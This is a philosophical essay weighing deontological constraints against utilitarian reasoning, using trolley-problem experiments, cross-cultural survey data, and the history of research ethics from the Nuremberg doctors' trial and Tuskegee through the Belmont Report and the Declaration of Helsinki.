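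The deontologist could reply that the problem comes from risk, and that when she knows exactly what will happen, she will at least never choose an outcome that is worse for someone and better for nobody. Kowalczyk's last case rules out this reply too. The deontologist can now see everybody, and A, B and C take turns on the bridge in that order, followed by A again. At each turn of A, B and C, she can push that person, leave, or wait for the next turn. If she leaves, the people stay where they are. The table is based on the assumption that dying from a push is no worse for someone than dying under the trolley.

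| What she does | Who dies | What seems better |
|---|---|---|
| Waits until A is on the bridge again | B and C | Pushing C, which saves B and costs nobody anything |
| Pushes C | C | Leaving while C is on the bridge, which kills nobody as a means |
| Leaves while C is on the bridge | A and B | Pushing B, which saves A |
| Pushes B | B | Leaving while B is on the bridge |
| Leaves while B is on the bridge | A and C | Pushing A, which saves C |
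| Pushes A | A | Leaving at once |
| Leaves at once, which mildly traumatises A | B and C | Waiting, which spares A the trauma |

The last row leads back to the first. Every option either kills someone as a means or does harm that she could have prevented without making anyone worse off. Bentham's Bulldog concludes that deontologists have no plausible reply, but an absolutist can answer that waiting is permissible. She will not push C to save B even though C is about to die anyway, just as the German court would not let the air force shoot down passengers who would probably have died in the crash. This position is consistent, but she has to tell B that she let him die to protect C from a push that would have left C no worse off.

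## What judgments about particular cases show

The suitcase cases count against constraints only if judgments about invented cases are evidence about morality. Deontologists rely on the same kind of evidence when they cite the surgeon who could kill one patient and use the organs to save five. If she knows that nobody will find out, that all five transplants will succeed, and that she will never do it again, then no patient loses trust in doctors and no official misjudges an exception. The utilitarian argument against operating then fails, but most people still think she must not operate.

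Deontologists treat this as a kind of controlled experiment. The case is described so that operating has no bad effect except the young man's death, which saving the five others outweighs, but he still refuses. If the operation still seems wrong, the natural conclusion is that his refusal matters apart from its effects.

### A habit outside its range

A utilitarian can explain the objection without accepting it. Hare wanted people to feel repugnance at breaking good principles. *The Rights Objection* suggests that someone brought up that way may recoil from the secret operation even if it is one of the rare exceptions.

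The objection is evidence for an independent constraint only to the extent that people would be less likely to make it if none existed. Suppose 95% of people would object if the constraint were real and they could recognise it, and 85% would object from habit alone. Someone who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely should then raise her confidence in the constraint from 50% to only about 53%.

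The deontologist answers that the judgment survives reflection. A visitor who steps onto the glass floor of a tower may feel afraid, but she doesn't believe she will fall. Someone who has thought carefully about the surgeon and accepted every stipulation usually still believes the operation is wrong. If habit were the whole explanation, we might expect the belief to fade and only the queasiness to remain. Suppose that, after careful thought, 90% of people would still object if the constraint were real, but only 30% would if they had nothing but the habit. Someone who was 50% confident that the constraint is real should then become 75% confident on finding that the objection survives.

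These numbers are invented, and the dispute is largely about what the real ones are. We can check a moral belief only against other beliefs, whereas engineers can test a glass floor directly. It is therefore as hard to show that the objection is a trustworthy perception as to show that it is a misfiring habit. The utilitarian's belief that the surgeon should save the larger number is just as hard to confirm or discredit.

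### Emotion and calculation

The psychologist Joshua Greene offered a more specific explanation, the dual-process theory, on which quick emotional reactions produce the judgments typical of deontologists, slower calculation produces those typical of consequentialists, and the two compete. Greene and Peter Singer argued that this gives us reason to distrust the deontological judgments. *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (Berker 2009) examines both the experiments behind the theory and the inference Greene and Singer draw from it.

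In the first study, from 2001, two groups of nine people answered questions about short dilemmas while a scanner tracked blood flow in their brains. Some dilemmas involved "up close and personal" harm, such as pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop a trolley. Others involved more remote harm, such as diverting the trolley onto one person. The personal dilemmas produced more activity in areas associated with emotion, and the impersonal ones in areas associated with abstract reasoning. A second study added thirty-two people and had similar results.

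Greene also predicted that people who approved of personal harm would answer more slowly, since they had to override an emotional response. They took 6.8 seconds on average, compared with 5.0 for those who disapproved. But the dilemmas included one about an architect who considers pushing his unpleasant boss off a building just to be rid of him. Almost everyone condemned this at once, which lowered the average time for disapproval. When Greene's team left out such cases, there was no longer a reliable difference. In a later experiment, a demanding mental task slowed consequentialist answers but not deontological ones, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that the task would make consequentialist answers rarer, but it did not. Dale and Gawronski note in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims* that many cognitive scientists have rejected the theory on empirical grounds.

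Even if the theory is right, the emotional judgments could still be correct. Horror at cruelty might be how people notice that cruelty is wrong. As Berker points out, psychologists can call a mental shortcut unreliable in arithmetic or probability because they know the right answers, but in ethics the two sides disagree about the right answers. Appealing to evolution does not help either, because evolution presumably also shaped the tendency to count lives.

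Two other findings are weaker evidence against deontology than they first appear. People with damage to a brain area involved in emotion approved of personal harm more often than others did, but many such patients make disastrous decisions in their own lives, so their judgments are a poor guide. In another experiment, people who had just watched a comedy sketch were more likely to approve of pushing the man than people who had watched a dull documentary. The sketch is irrelevant to whether pushing him is right, so some people's verdicts on the footbridge are clearly unstable. But we can't infer from this which group was nearer the truth.

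### Pushing a man and dropping him

A better debunking argument leaves emotion out. A judgment is unreliable to the extent that it depends on something morally irrelevant, whichever part of the brain produces it.

Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing Moral Buttons*, looked for such a factor. They asked people in public places in New York and Boston to rate, on a nine-point scale, how acceptable it would be to kill a workman on a footbridge to save five others. Each person read one of four versions, in which the agent pushes the workman with his hands, pushes him with a pole, or drops him through a trapdoor using a nearby or a distant switch. Neither touching the victim nor standing near him made a significant difference. Participants rated pushing him with the pole 0.40 standard deviations less acceptable than using the nearby switch. The team called this factor *personal force*,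 meaning that the agent's muscles produce the force that strikes the victim.

In a further experiment, the victim stands on a narrow footbridge between the agent and a switch that would divert the trolley. If the agent knocks him to his death while running to the switch, people find this about as acceptable as diverting a trolley onto someone, but they find it less acceptable if the agent pushes him out of the way. Personal force made a difference only when the agent intended the harmful act. Cushman and Greene (2011) add that people tend to regard physical force as morally irrelevant, even though their intuitions respond to it.

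The 2009 experiments also tested the utilitarian suggestion that people do not really accept the stipulations. The team excluded 31 of the 664 participants because they said they could not or would not suspend disbelief. It asked the rest how likely the plan was to work as described, or to turn out better or worse. Those who expected worse results rated the killing less acceptable, so disbelief probably explains part of the objection. But Greene and colleagues warn that people may have invented pessimistic forecasts to justify a verdict they had already reached. The effect of personal force also remained after the team allowed for the forecasts. Unfamiliar settings may distort judgments in other ways too. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, moved a trolley problem into a more familiar context and found that an effect of the agent's role reversed.

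This seems to remove only part of the case for a constraint. Someone who thinks it worse to push a man than to drop him through a trapdoor should probably revise one of the two judgments. But dropping him still scored only about 5 out of 9. Pushing him out of the way also scored about 5, in a separate sample, which is higher than pushing him into the trolley's path. Greene (2016) concedes in *Solving the Trolley Problem* that personal force does not explain this last difference, since the agent pushes in both cases. A Kantian can explain it by noting that only the agent who pushes the man in front of the trolley needs his body.

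Other results fit the Kantian explanation less well. People rated turning a trolley onto a track where a man's body will stop it about as acceptable as turning it onto one where a heavy weight will stop it and the man dies as a side effect. In a reanalysis of nineteen other dilemmas, people rated harm as a means somewhat less acceptable than harm as a side effect, even without personal force (3.58 against 4.25 on a seven-point scale). Using a person therefore seems to affect people's judgments, but less than many philosophers assume, and pushing him affects them more than it should.

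Berker doubts that such findings advance the argument at all. The claim that personal force is morally irrelevant is itself a moral judgment, which no brain scan can supply. And deontologists do not accept that their judgments depend only on force. Kamm, for example, thinks it permissible to push a giant turntable carrying five people out of a trolley's path, even though the turntable will crush a bystander. A deontologist can also reply that consequentialist judgments leave out something relevant, such as the authority of the person whom the agent would kill, which returns us to the original disagreement.

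He is right about the scans, but probably too dismissive of experiments like the 2009 ones. Philosophers had not worked out by reflection alone that muscular force was partly shaping people's judgments, and anyone who agrees that it is irrelevant now has a reason to rely less on the footbridge and more on cases without pushing. The secret operation is a mixed case, since the surgeon cuts with her own hands. The young man refused, while the workman on the footbridge was never asked. The experiments on personal force vary how the agent kills and whether he intends the harm, but not whether the victim agreed, which is what matters most to a defender of dignity.

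A refusal to sacrifice someone can also reflect a general reluctance to act. The model in *Beyond Trolleyology* separates this reluctance from sensitivity to consequences and to moral norms. Someone who would leave any dangerous situation alone will answer "don't push" even if they don't believe the man has a right not to be pushed.

### The same dilemmas in other countries

Objections to killing one to save five would be even weaker evidence if they came only from Western moral or religious teaching. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports how 70,000 website visitors judged three cases. On average across countries, 81% would divert a trolley onto a side track where it kills one person. When the track loops back, so that the trolley stops only because it hits the person, 72% would divert it. Only 51% would push the man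 off the footbridge. The three cases ranked in the same order in every country.

Acceptance of the sacrifice falls by nine percentage points when the victim's body becomes necessary for saving the others, and by another twenty-one when the agent has to push him. The first drop is what one would expect from a ban on using people, although philosophers disagree about whether the agent in the loop case intends the death. The second drop is larger and varies much more between countries.

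The 51% figure also counts against the claim that nearly everybody rejects such sacrifices. The sample was unusual, since about three-quarters of those who completed a follow-up survey were men and about three-quarters were under 32. But acceptance of footbridge-type killings has been rising for decades, and other research has found it to be 45 to 60% among people born after 1990. Everyone Thomson asked in 1985 condemned the surgeon. The surgeon's case is worse than the footbridge case in several ways, and results about trolleys may not carry over to it.

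In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) repeated the personal-force experiments with 27,502 people in 45 countries. The team excluded 80.6% of them from the main analysis, mostly because they already knew such dilemmas. The table gives the results for the trolley versions. A Bayes factor measures how many times more likely the data are if an effect exists than if it does not, and the team counted anything above 10 as strong evidence.

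| Group of countries | Fall in acceptability with personal force (nine-point scale) | Bayes factor for force mattering more when the harm is intended | The same, including people who knew the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 0.59 | 1.5 × 10¹¹ | 1.28 × 10³⁰ |
| Southern | 1.10 | 9.4 | 3.1 × 10⁶ |
| Eastern | 0.85 | 0.6 | 2.9 |

Personal force made killing less acceptable in all three groups, but by about a point at most. It mattered more for intended harm in Western countries. The evidence for this elsewhere depends on which participants are included, and for Eastern countries it remains inconclusive. The effect of force alone was about as large when Bago and colleagues included people who already knew the dilemmas. Familiarity with a case therefore doesn't remove a reaction that people tend to disown when someone points it out. So a deontologist who appeals to a judgment that has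 survived years of discussion needs to show more than that she still holds it.

Agreement between cultures does not settle whether a judgment is true, because people might share it by recognising the same moral fact or by having the same bias. Awad and colleagues infer that the universal order comes from basic cognitive processes, but *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* objects that they give no evidence for this. The results still count against the idea that Kant's readers, or any one religion, invented the distinction between diverting a trolley and pushing a man.

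### Whom people trust

The same 2020 study found that people accept sacrifice less often in countries where it is hard to leave old friends and make new ones. The correlation was 0.64 for the footbridge, and the association remained after the researchers controlled for wealth, individualism and religiosity. They suggest that reputation is the reason. Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett found in 2016, as have others, that people trust those who endorse such sacrifices less and are less likely to choose them as social partners. Where friends are hard to replace, people have more to lose by seeming willing to push a man off a bridge. This explanation remains a conjecture, because researchers had shown the effect on trust only in Western countries.

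The finding on trust supports the utilitarian derivation of constraints. Rule utilitarians argue that a society whose surgeons make exceptions will lose the trust of its patients, and the finding is some evidence that people withdraw trust even from those who merely *approve* of exceptions. It also weakens the stipulation of secrecy. A surgeon can keep one operation secret, but it is harder to hide for a whole career that she would be willing to do it, and patients who sensed this would avoid her even if she never did it. *The Rights Objection* adds that a utilitarian known to have sacrificed someone would also put others off utilitarianism, so the lives they might have saved as utilitarians would be lost. It cites a 2018 paper by Everett and colleagues on this reputational damage.

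The finding can also support a debunking argument. If refusing to sacrifice people makes someone an attractive friend, people would have a motive to refuse whether or not constraints exist. A deontologist will reply that we trust those who refuse because they respect our claims, as we hope a surgeon or a friend will. The experiments do not show which explanation is right, since both predict that people will trust the refuser. Nor can trust explain why the operation would be wrong if nobody ever sensed anything untrustworthy about the surgeon.

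### Costs on the other side

Utilitarians can also reply that their rivals face cases just as bad. *The Rights Objection* changes the surgeon's dilemma so that killing the patient would yield organs for a million people. An absolutist has to let them all die. She also seems committed to forbidding a procedure that is certain to save millions if it carries even a tiny risk of killing him. A deontologist who lets the constraint give way when enough lives are at stake avoids both results but has to defend the threshold she picks.

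This reply is fair, but it does not help the utilitarian much if particular judgments are the evidence. Most people think the surgeon may not kill to save five but might have to if the alternative were a million deaths. The threshold view fits both judgments, whereas utilitarianism fits only the second and absolutism only the first. The complaint that the threshold is arbitrary is an objection to the view's structure, not its verdicts. A utilitarian who presses it asks us to give up a judgment about a case for the sake of a simpler theory. That can be reasonable, but then she can't dismiss the judgment about the five as worthless while relying on the one about the million.

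She can instead argue that we attend unequally to the people involved. We picture the young man arriving for his check-up but think of the five only as a number, and *The Rights Objection* asks why it is so easy to ignore them. Anyone who objects to the operation should imagine the five as vividly as the one. But the objection might remain, because a person can grieve for all five and still think they have no claim on the young man's organs.

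Philosophers have probably reflected on these cases more than anyone else. In PhilPapers' *Footbridge* (2020), a survey question with 1,740 respondents, 56% accepted or leaned towards not pushing the man and 22% towards pushing him. Most of the others were undecided, thought the question unclear, or denied that it has an answer. In PhilPapers (2020), 66% favoured diverting the trolley and 12% opposed it, compared with 68% and 8% in 2009. A judgment that most philosophers keep after hearing the arguments against it is unlikely to result merely from a failure to think the case through.

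The figures are still weak evidence for an independent constraint. Some of the 56% may be utilitarians who pictured a real bridge and doubted that the man's body would stop anything, and others may think that the best rules forbid pushing. Philosophers also learn the footbridge as a standard example against utilitarianism, often before they have a theory of their own. The 22% includes people who find the push as repellent as anyone does, but whom an argument has convinced that their revulsion is mistaken.

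## The rules for research on human beings and the arguments for them

In 1946 and 1947, lawyers argued about real sacrifices similar to those in the surgeon and footbridge cases. Doctors who had experimented on concentration camp inmates stood trial in Nuremberg, and part of their defence was that a few people had suffered so that many could live. The American judges convicted most of them and drew up ten rules for research on human beings, the first of which requires consent. *Human Sacrifice and Human Experimentation* (1997) describes a conflict in all such research between respect for individual inviolability and the pursuit of knowledge that benefits mankind. Utilitarians and deontologists both defend rules like the judges', but their reasons lead to different conclusions when following a rule has bad consequences.

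### The doctors' trial

*Fifty Years Later* (Shuster, 1997) outlines the case. Twenty-three people, all but three of them physicians, stood trial. The judges convicted sixteen and sentenced seven of them to death. At the Dachau camp, doctors had used inmates for experiments on high altitude, hypothermia and seawater, looking for ways to protect German airmen and soldiers. The defendants' lawyers argued that the state had ordered the experiments, and that the good of the state comes before the good of the individual.

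The best-known defendant was Karl Brandt, who had been Hitler's attending surgeon. He told Leo Alexander, an American physician who advised the prosecution, that German doctors regarded the state as an individual to whom they owed their first medical duty. He compared sacrificing patients and prisoners to cutting cancer cells out of a body. Rawls's charge that utilitarians treat a society like one person seems unfair to most utilitarians, but it does describe Brandt's view. A utilitarian can reject his reasoning as firmly as Rawls would, because a state feels no pain and an inmate's suffering counts as much as an airman's.

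Brandt's lawyer, Robert Servatius, tried a better version of the defence on the prosecution's expert witness, the physiologist Andrew Ivy. The exchange appears in the Nuernberg Military Tribunal's *Extract from the Testimony of Prosecution Expert Witness Dr. Andrew C. Ivy*. Servatius asked Ivy to imagine a city with a raging plague. A doctor has a drug that might stop it but must test it on somebody, and the mayor offers him a criminal condemned to death. Ivy said he would refuse. He explained that if doctors kill whenever they think it will do good, the public will lose faith in them, and medicine will no longer be able to do any good.

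Servatius asked whether the prisoner's life must be preserved even if the whole city perished. According to the Nuernberg Military Tribunal's record, Ivy replied, "In order to maintain intact the method of doing good, yes." He also said that nothing could justify killing five people to save five hundred. An absolutist would agree with both answers, but Ivy gave a rule utilitarian's reason for them. He appealed to the good that medicine would do in the long run, not to any claim the prisoner had against the doctor.

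This left Ivy open to the reasonable objection that, if the prohibition exists to protect the good that medicine can do, saving a city might be worth more. Servatius asked whether a political leader could order the experiment. Ivy conceded that he could, after taking the best available advice, but said the doctor should still refuse (Nuernberg Military Tribunal, on the next page of the record). In his closing plea, which Harvard's Nuremberg Trials Project has published, Servatius reminded the judges that even Ivy had granted this authority. He also asked what the airman who bombed Hiroshima had thought, and said that if the state may never use compulsion, "human rights require the downfall of human beings".

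A statement printed elsewhere in the Nuernberg Military Tribunal's record gives the reason Ivy left out. According to the statement, nobody, however important his aims, has the right to reduce other people to guinea pigs by force, because that is "a violation of the dignity of the individual". Someone who holds this view can refuse the mayor without predicting anything about public trust. She still has to explain to the citizens why one condemned man's claim outweighs all their lives, but Servatius could not have led her so easily to concede what Ivy did.

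Ivy did have one very good utilitarian point. When Servatius suggested that angry citizens would kill a doctor who refused to experiment, Ivy replied that they could not know whether the drug worked, and that the doctor could not know either until he had experimented. Philosophers stipulate that the five patients in the surgeon's dilemma will live, but nobody can stipulate the result of an experiment, since its purpose is to find out. Servatius's own example has this problem. He defended phosgene gas experiments that by his account killed four condemned prisoners. He said they were justified because Germany was 45 million gas masks short and expected an attack on its women and children, but the attack never came.

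The defence also argued that consent was a sham everywhere. In the *Transcript for NMT 1*, the defendant Gerhard Rose, a specialist in tropical medicine, told the judges that most "volunteers" for dangerous research were ignorant, poor or in distress, and that doctors who thought otherwise were deceiving themselves. He cited the forms that American researchers gave prisoners before infecting them with malaria. He thought it more honest for a community to impose the sacrifice on criminals openly and take responsibility for it. Werner Leibbrand, a German psychiatrist who testified for the prosecution, also thought the American prisoners were in a forced situation and could not be volunteers. Ivy disagreed because he thought prisoners in a democracy could refuse without fear.

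Rose's conclusion doesn't follow from his observation. If poor and frightened people cannot consent freely, that is a reason to stop using them in experiments, not to stop asking for their consent. But his observation was accurate enough to trouble anyone who thinks a signature makes an experiment permissible.

### What the judges required

The judges noted that defenders of human experimentation justify it by results that benefit society and that no other method can produce. They then set out the rules now known as *The Nuremberg Code* (1947). The first rule calls the voluntary consent of the subject "absolutely essential". The subject must have the legal capacity to consent, be free from force, fraud and duress, and know the experiment's nature, duration, purpose, methods and hazards. Whoever runs the experiment is personally responsible for the quality of the consent. Another rule lets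 subjects leave the experiment if continuing seems impossible to them.

Most of the other rules concern harm and benefit. The experiment must promise useful results that researchers cannot get any other way, and animal studies must come first. The risk must never exceed what the humanitarian importance of the problem justifies. Researchers may not proceed if they have prior reason to expect death or disabling injury, "except, perhaps", when they serve as subjects themselves.

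These rules combine the two structures Nozick distinguished. A researcher weighs risks against benefits, but only among experiments the subjects have agreed to, so consent works as a side constraint. The judges did not explain why consent has this status. A deontologist can read the first rule as recognising each person's authority over their own body, and a utilitarian can read it as a rule too useful to allow exceptions.

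According to Shuster, the judges took much of their wording from Alexander and Ivy but insisted more strongly on consent and added the right to withdraw. Traditional medical ethics, which goes back to the Hippocratic Oath, relies on the doctor to judge what is best for the patient. Shuster argues that this trust is misplaced in research, where the doctor's main aim is to test a hypothesis.

Ivy admitted that the American Medical Association had adopted its principles in December 1946 expressly for the trial, and said that nobody had written any down before. He was wrong. The German interior ministry had issued guidelines in 1931 that prohibited experiments without consent, though written rules offer little protection when a government decides that some people don't matter.

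No country has adopted the Code in full as law. Its consent rule did enter international law through the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which bans medical experiments without free consent in the same article that bans torture and degrading treatment.

### Tuskegee

American researchers broke the first rule both before the judges wrote it and for 25 years afterwards. In 1932 the US Public Health Service began to study how syphilis develops when nobody treats it. According to *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*, published by the CDC, the American public health agency, the researchers enrolled 600 Black men in Alabama, 399 with syphilis and 201 without. They told the men they were being treated for "bad blood", a local name for several ailments, and gave them medical examinations, meals and burial insurance. By 1943 penicillin was the treatment of choice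 for syphilis, but the researchers did not offer it. The study ended in 1972, after the Associated Press reported on it. The government settled a lawsuit for $10 million in 1974, and President Clinton apologised in 1997.

The Tuskegee researchers recruited men who already had syphilis and watched it progress. They did not infect the men, as the CDC points out in its answers to common questions. A prohibition on harming people therefore doesn't capture everything that was wrong with the study, and someone who drew a sharp line between doing harm and allowing it might think better of Tuskegee than of the Dachau experiments. The Kantian ban on mere use covers the case more easily, because the researchers needed the men untreated, lied to keep them in the study, and gave them no chance to decide whether to take part.

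A government panel concluded in 1972 that the Tuskegee syphilis study was "ethically unjustified" because its results were "disproportionately meager compared with known risks to human subjects involved". This is an odd reason to condemn it. Better results would have weakened the panel's argument, but the men would have had the same complaint even if the study had transformed the treatment of syphilis. Perhaps the panel chose the argument least open to dispute, since neither side could defend an experiment that harmed people and taught doctors so little.

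### Respect for persons and the participant's interests

Congress responded in 1974 by creating a commission to identify the principles that should govern research. *The Belmont Report*, which presented the commission's conclusions in 1979, named three. Respect for persons requires researchers to treat people as autonomous agents and to protect those whose autonomy is diminished. Beneficence requires them to do no harm, maximise possible benefits and minimise possible harms. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it. In the nineteenth century, for instance, poor patients on public wards served as subjects while private patients received most of the benefits.

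The commissioners derived the requirement of consent mainly from respect for persons, and the assessment of risks mainly from beneficence. They therefore justified consent separately from the aim of reducing harm. They thought benefits to other people could sometimes be enough to justify an experiment's risks, "so long as the subjects' rights have been protected". But they held that brutal or inhumane treatment is never justified, whatever the benefit and whoever agrees to it.

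The Belmont Report is less strict about autonomy than this suggests. It defines overriding a person's considered judgment as a lack of respect only when there are "no compelling reasons to do so". It does not define a compelling reason, and Servatius would certainly have argued that the plague was one. The report also recognizes that respect for persons can support conflicting conclusions about research in prisons. Prisoners should have the same chance as others to volunteer, but prison may put pressure on them to do so. Ivy and Leibbrand had disagreed about that pressure.

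The main international statement of these rules is the Declaration of Helsinki, which the World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' organisations, first adopted in 1964. The association announced the current version in *Revised Declaration of Helsinki adopted by the global medical community* (2024), after a 30-month revision. It replaces the term "subjects", used in earlier versions, with "participants".

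Under the *WMA Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), researchers may enrol people capable of consent only if they freely agree, and participants may withdraw at any time without reprisal. An independent committee must approve the protocol before research begins and may later suspend the study. The importance of the objective must outweigh the risks and burdens to participants. If people cannot consent, a legal representative must agree for them. If the study is unlikely to benefit them, it must also concern the health of the group they belong to, be impossible to carry out on people who can consent, and involve only minimal risk and burden. The clause on what researchers owe to a control group has caused far more controversy than these rules.

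Under the most important sentence in the Declaration, the purposes of medical research, including new knowledge and better treatments, can never take precedence over the rights and interests of individual participants. The 2024 version adds that its principles also hold in public health emergencies, so the association in effect agrees with Ivy about the plague.

A strict reading of the sentence would forbid a great deal of ordinary research. Drawing blood from a healthy volunteer slightly harms her interests, only for the sake of knowledge. Since the Declaration allows such studies when the objective is important enough, the sentence must mean something weaker. One sensible reading is that her rights limit what researchers may do for any purpose, while her interests limit how much risk they may ask her to accept. A deontologist can explain why rights would have this priority. A utilitarian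 can endorse the sentence as guidance for researchers, but not as a statement of how much her interests count, since the future patients who would benefit from the knowledge also have interests.

### Progress as an optional goal

The philosopher Hans Jonas made the most influential case for putting participants first. He was an outsider to the subject. According to Humanum Review's *Treating the Body as a Thing*, he had just published a book on the philosophy of the organism when the American Academy of Arts and Sciences invited him to speak at a conference in 1968. The journal *Daedalus* published his lecture the next year as "Philosophical Reflections on Experimenting with Human Subjects". Jonas reversed the usual burden of proof by presuming that using people in experiments is wrong and asking what could justify it.

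Jonas's diagnosis differs slightly from Kant's. He thought the main trouble with experiments is that they make a person into a thing, not that they use her as a means, since people use one another as means in all kinds of social arrangements. A soldier under orders still acts, and has an enemy and a cause, even if he would rather be elsewhere, whereas an experimental subject is acted on, as a sample that stands for other people. Jonas thought that permission alone does not put this right, and that only someone who wills the research as her own purpose remains a person while taking part. His requirement is stricter than Korsgaard's test, because the person must actually share the end, rather than merely be able to share it.

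He concluded that researchers should look for subjects first among the people who understand the research best and identify with it most, starting with the researchers themselves. They should turn to poorer, less educated and more dependent people only with great reluctance, and should enrol the sick only in studies of their own disease. This directly answers Rose, because if most volunteers are ignorant or desperate, researchers have been recruiting in the wrong order.

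Jonas also argued that medical progress is an optional goal. A society has to resist threats to its existence, and extraordinary danger might excuse extraordinary measures, but it will survive if it conquers heart disease a generation later than it could have. He held that our descendants have a right to inherit an undamaged planet but no right to cures that nobody has yet discovered. A society that gave up its moral values to speed up research would, in his view, lose something it could not do without.

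One objection to Jonas is that progress isn't optional for someone who is dying. When he says that slow progress does not threaten society, he treats a disease that kills steadily as tolerable because society survives it. Brandt also put the survival of the whole ahead of individual lives. A utilitarian will say that a million deaths spread over twenty years are as bad as a million deaths from plague in a single year.

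Jonas can grant that these deaths are terrible and still reply that they give no one a claim on another person's body. The patients who will die before a cure arrives are like the surgeon's five, who need the young man's organs but have no right to them. This reply is strong against a government that wants to conscript subjects, but much weaker against someone who wants to pay for more research with willing volunteers, since that violates no one's claim. Jonas's word "optional" applies to both cases, but his argument supports it only in the first.

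His order of recruitment also has a drawback. Researchers and their well-educated friends are few and similar to one another, so a drug tested on them may not work for other people or may harm them. The 2024 Declaration states that leaving vulnerable groups out of research can perpetuate their disadvantages.

### Harm, bias and trust

A utilitarian can defend nearly all of these rules without relying on the distinction between persons and things. Unwilling subjects suffer pain, injury and fear, and people who can refuse will avoid the risks that matter most to them, even when a researcher might not guess what those are.

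Researchers are also poor judges of their own experiments, because they gain knowledge, reputation and money while someone else bears the risks. In 1966 the Harvard anaesthetist Henry Beecher described 22 studies, many from leading institutions, in which researchers had endangered patients, usually without telling them. A few years after testifying on research ethics, Ivy began to promote a cancer drug called Krebiozen, and he kept defending it after government chemists identified it as creatine, a common substance in muscle. If someone so well versed in research ethics could misjudge a drug's benefits so badly, no investigator should decide alone whether an experiment justifies risking a stranger's life.

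Under the earlier formula for overriding consent, an exception does more good than harm only if officials are right often enough to make up for lost trust. Experiments are a poor case for exceptions on both counts. Most new treatments turn out to be no better than existing ones, so few forced experiments would save lives even if the officials were honest. Research also depends on volunteers, and a scandal in one study can leave the next without them.

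These arguments fit Nuremberg and Tuskegee very well, because the researchers there were wrong about nearly everything that could have excused them. They also explain why the rules should be rigid. But they imply that the men at Tuskegee are only part of the reason researchers must ask permission, since part of the wrong is that other people lose confidence. Economists and doctors can at least measure that loss.

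### Whether scandals reduce trust

In "Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men" (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2018), the economists Marcella Alsan and Marianne Wanamaker estimated how the 1972 disclosure of the Tuskegee study affected Black men's health. They expected the news to affect those who most resembled the victims, so they compared older Black men with Black women and with white men, before and after 1972, at different distances from Macon County, where the study took place. After the disclosure, Black men living closer to the county went to doctors less and died sooner. Alsan and Wanamaker estimated that Black men's life expectancy at 45 fell by up to 1.5 years, about 35% of the gap between Black and white men in 1980.

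If that is right, the indirect harm was far greater than the direct harm. If the study had cost each of the 399 infected men ten years of life, the direct loss would have been 3,990 years. A loss of 1.5 years each among only 10,000 other men would have come to 15,000 years.

Kaestner (2024) criticizes the estimate in *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment*, a comment on the article, but accepts that such a study could plausibly have created mistrust of the medical profession. Showing that mistrust caused the deaths is harder. The method assumes that, without the disclosure, the gaps between these groups would have changed in the same way near Macon County as far from it. But the area near Macon County is in the Deep South, where hospital desegregation and the arrival of public health insurance were changing access to medicine at about the same time. The comparison groups reduce this problem but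 probably don't eliminate it, and an effect as large as 1.5 years from a news story needs strong evidence.

The effect on research itself seems smaller than the argument from trust would suggest. David Wendler and colleagues (2006), in *Are Racial and Ethnic Minorities Less Willing to Participate in Health Research?*, reviewed twenty studies that recorded the decisions of more than 70,000 people. In the ten studies of clinical treatments, 45.3% of African Americans and 41.8% of non-Hispanic whites agreed to take part, a difference that chance could explain. The same year, Ralph Katz and colleagues found in a telephone survey of 1,133 adults in four American cities that Black respondents were more afraid of taking part in research than white respondents, but said they were just as willing.

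Tuskegee may have done damage that would not show up in either result, because researchers never get to invite people who avoid doctors. Abuse by researchers may drive people away from medical care, but nobody has shown that one scandal makes research much harder. Ivy's prediction that it would destroy medicine's ability to do good looks exaggerated. A utilitarian who relies on trust should therefore treat it as one consideration among several and rest more of her case on harm and bias.

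The Alabama evidence also creates a problem for the utilitarian. On Alsan and Wanamaker's account, disclosure of the study shortened people's lives, so a journalist in 1972 who expected this had a utilitarian reason to end the study quietly. The utilitarian can answer that secrecy would probably have failed, because the researchers had been publishing their results in medical journals since 1936, and that publicity led to the reforms of 1974. Both points are good, but she is still weighing whether to tell the men what had been done to them, and most people would say that the men had a right to know.

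### Consent, review and limits on risk

The two sides support the same three rules in ordinary circumstances, but they hold them with different degrees of firmness.

| Rule | Utilitarian support | Deontological support | Whether consent can waive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No research without consent | Very firm, because exceptions invite harm, error and distrust | Firm whatever the effects, except perhaps in a catastrophe | Participants can agree not to know certain details |
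| Independent review | Firm while it prevents more harm than it causes by delay | Firm as a check on deception and unfairness, less so for well-informed volunteers | Not under the Declaration of Helsinki |
| Limits on risk | Firm against wasteful risks, with no fixed ceiling | Divided between those who stress choice and those who stress duties to oneself | Yes on the first view, no on the second |

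Deontologists are usually stricter about consent than utilitarians, but both allow some exceptions. The Belmont Report lets researchers withhold some information when the study would otherwise be impossible, provided that they hide no more than minimal risks and debrief participants afterwards where appropriate. The Declaration of Helsinki allows research on unconscious patients in an emergency if a committee has approved it, no representative is available and the study cannot wait. Researchers must then seek consent as soon as they can. A utilitarian can easily accept this emergency exception. A deontologist can accept it because the patient has not refused, and because the condition that prevents her from consenting is the one under study. Neither reason applies to the surgeon, whose patient is awake and has refused.

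Review committees can raise concerns that a subject's consent doesn't settle. A poor man may fully understand an experiment and agree to it because he needs the money, but the committee can still ask why researchers recruited in his neighbourhood. Someone who bases constraints on authority over one's own body will find it harder to explain why a healthy scientist who wants to take a risk needs the committee's permission. She might say that the scientist is free to take the risk, but that the institution must satisfy itself that it isn't exploiting him. A utilitarian judges review by the harm it prevents, and also counts the harm to patients when a committee delays a useful drug by a year.

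On the question of risk, some deontologists seem to side with utilitarians against the Code. Suppose that a healthy woman in Servatius's city offers to take a drug that will almost certainly kill her but might stop the plague. The Code forbids the doctor to accept. A utilitarian would want him to accept if the chance of success were good enough, and would worry only about error, pressure and bad precedent. Someone who follows Quinn in giving people the main say over their own bodies seems to have no objection. To defend the Code here, a deontologist has to think, as Fahmy does, that consent cannot release others from the duty not to kill.

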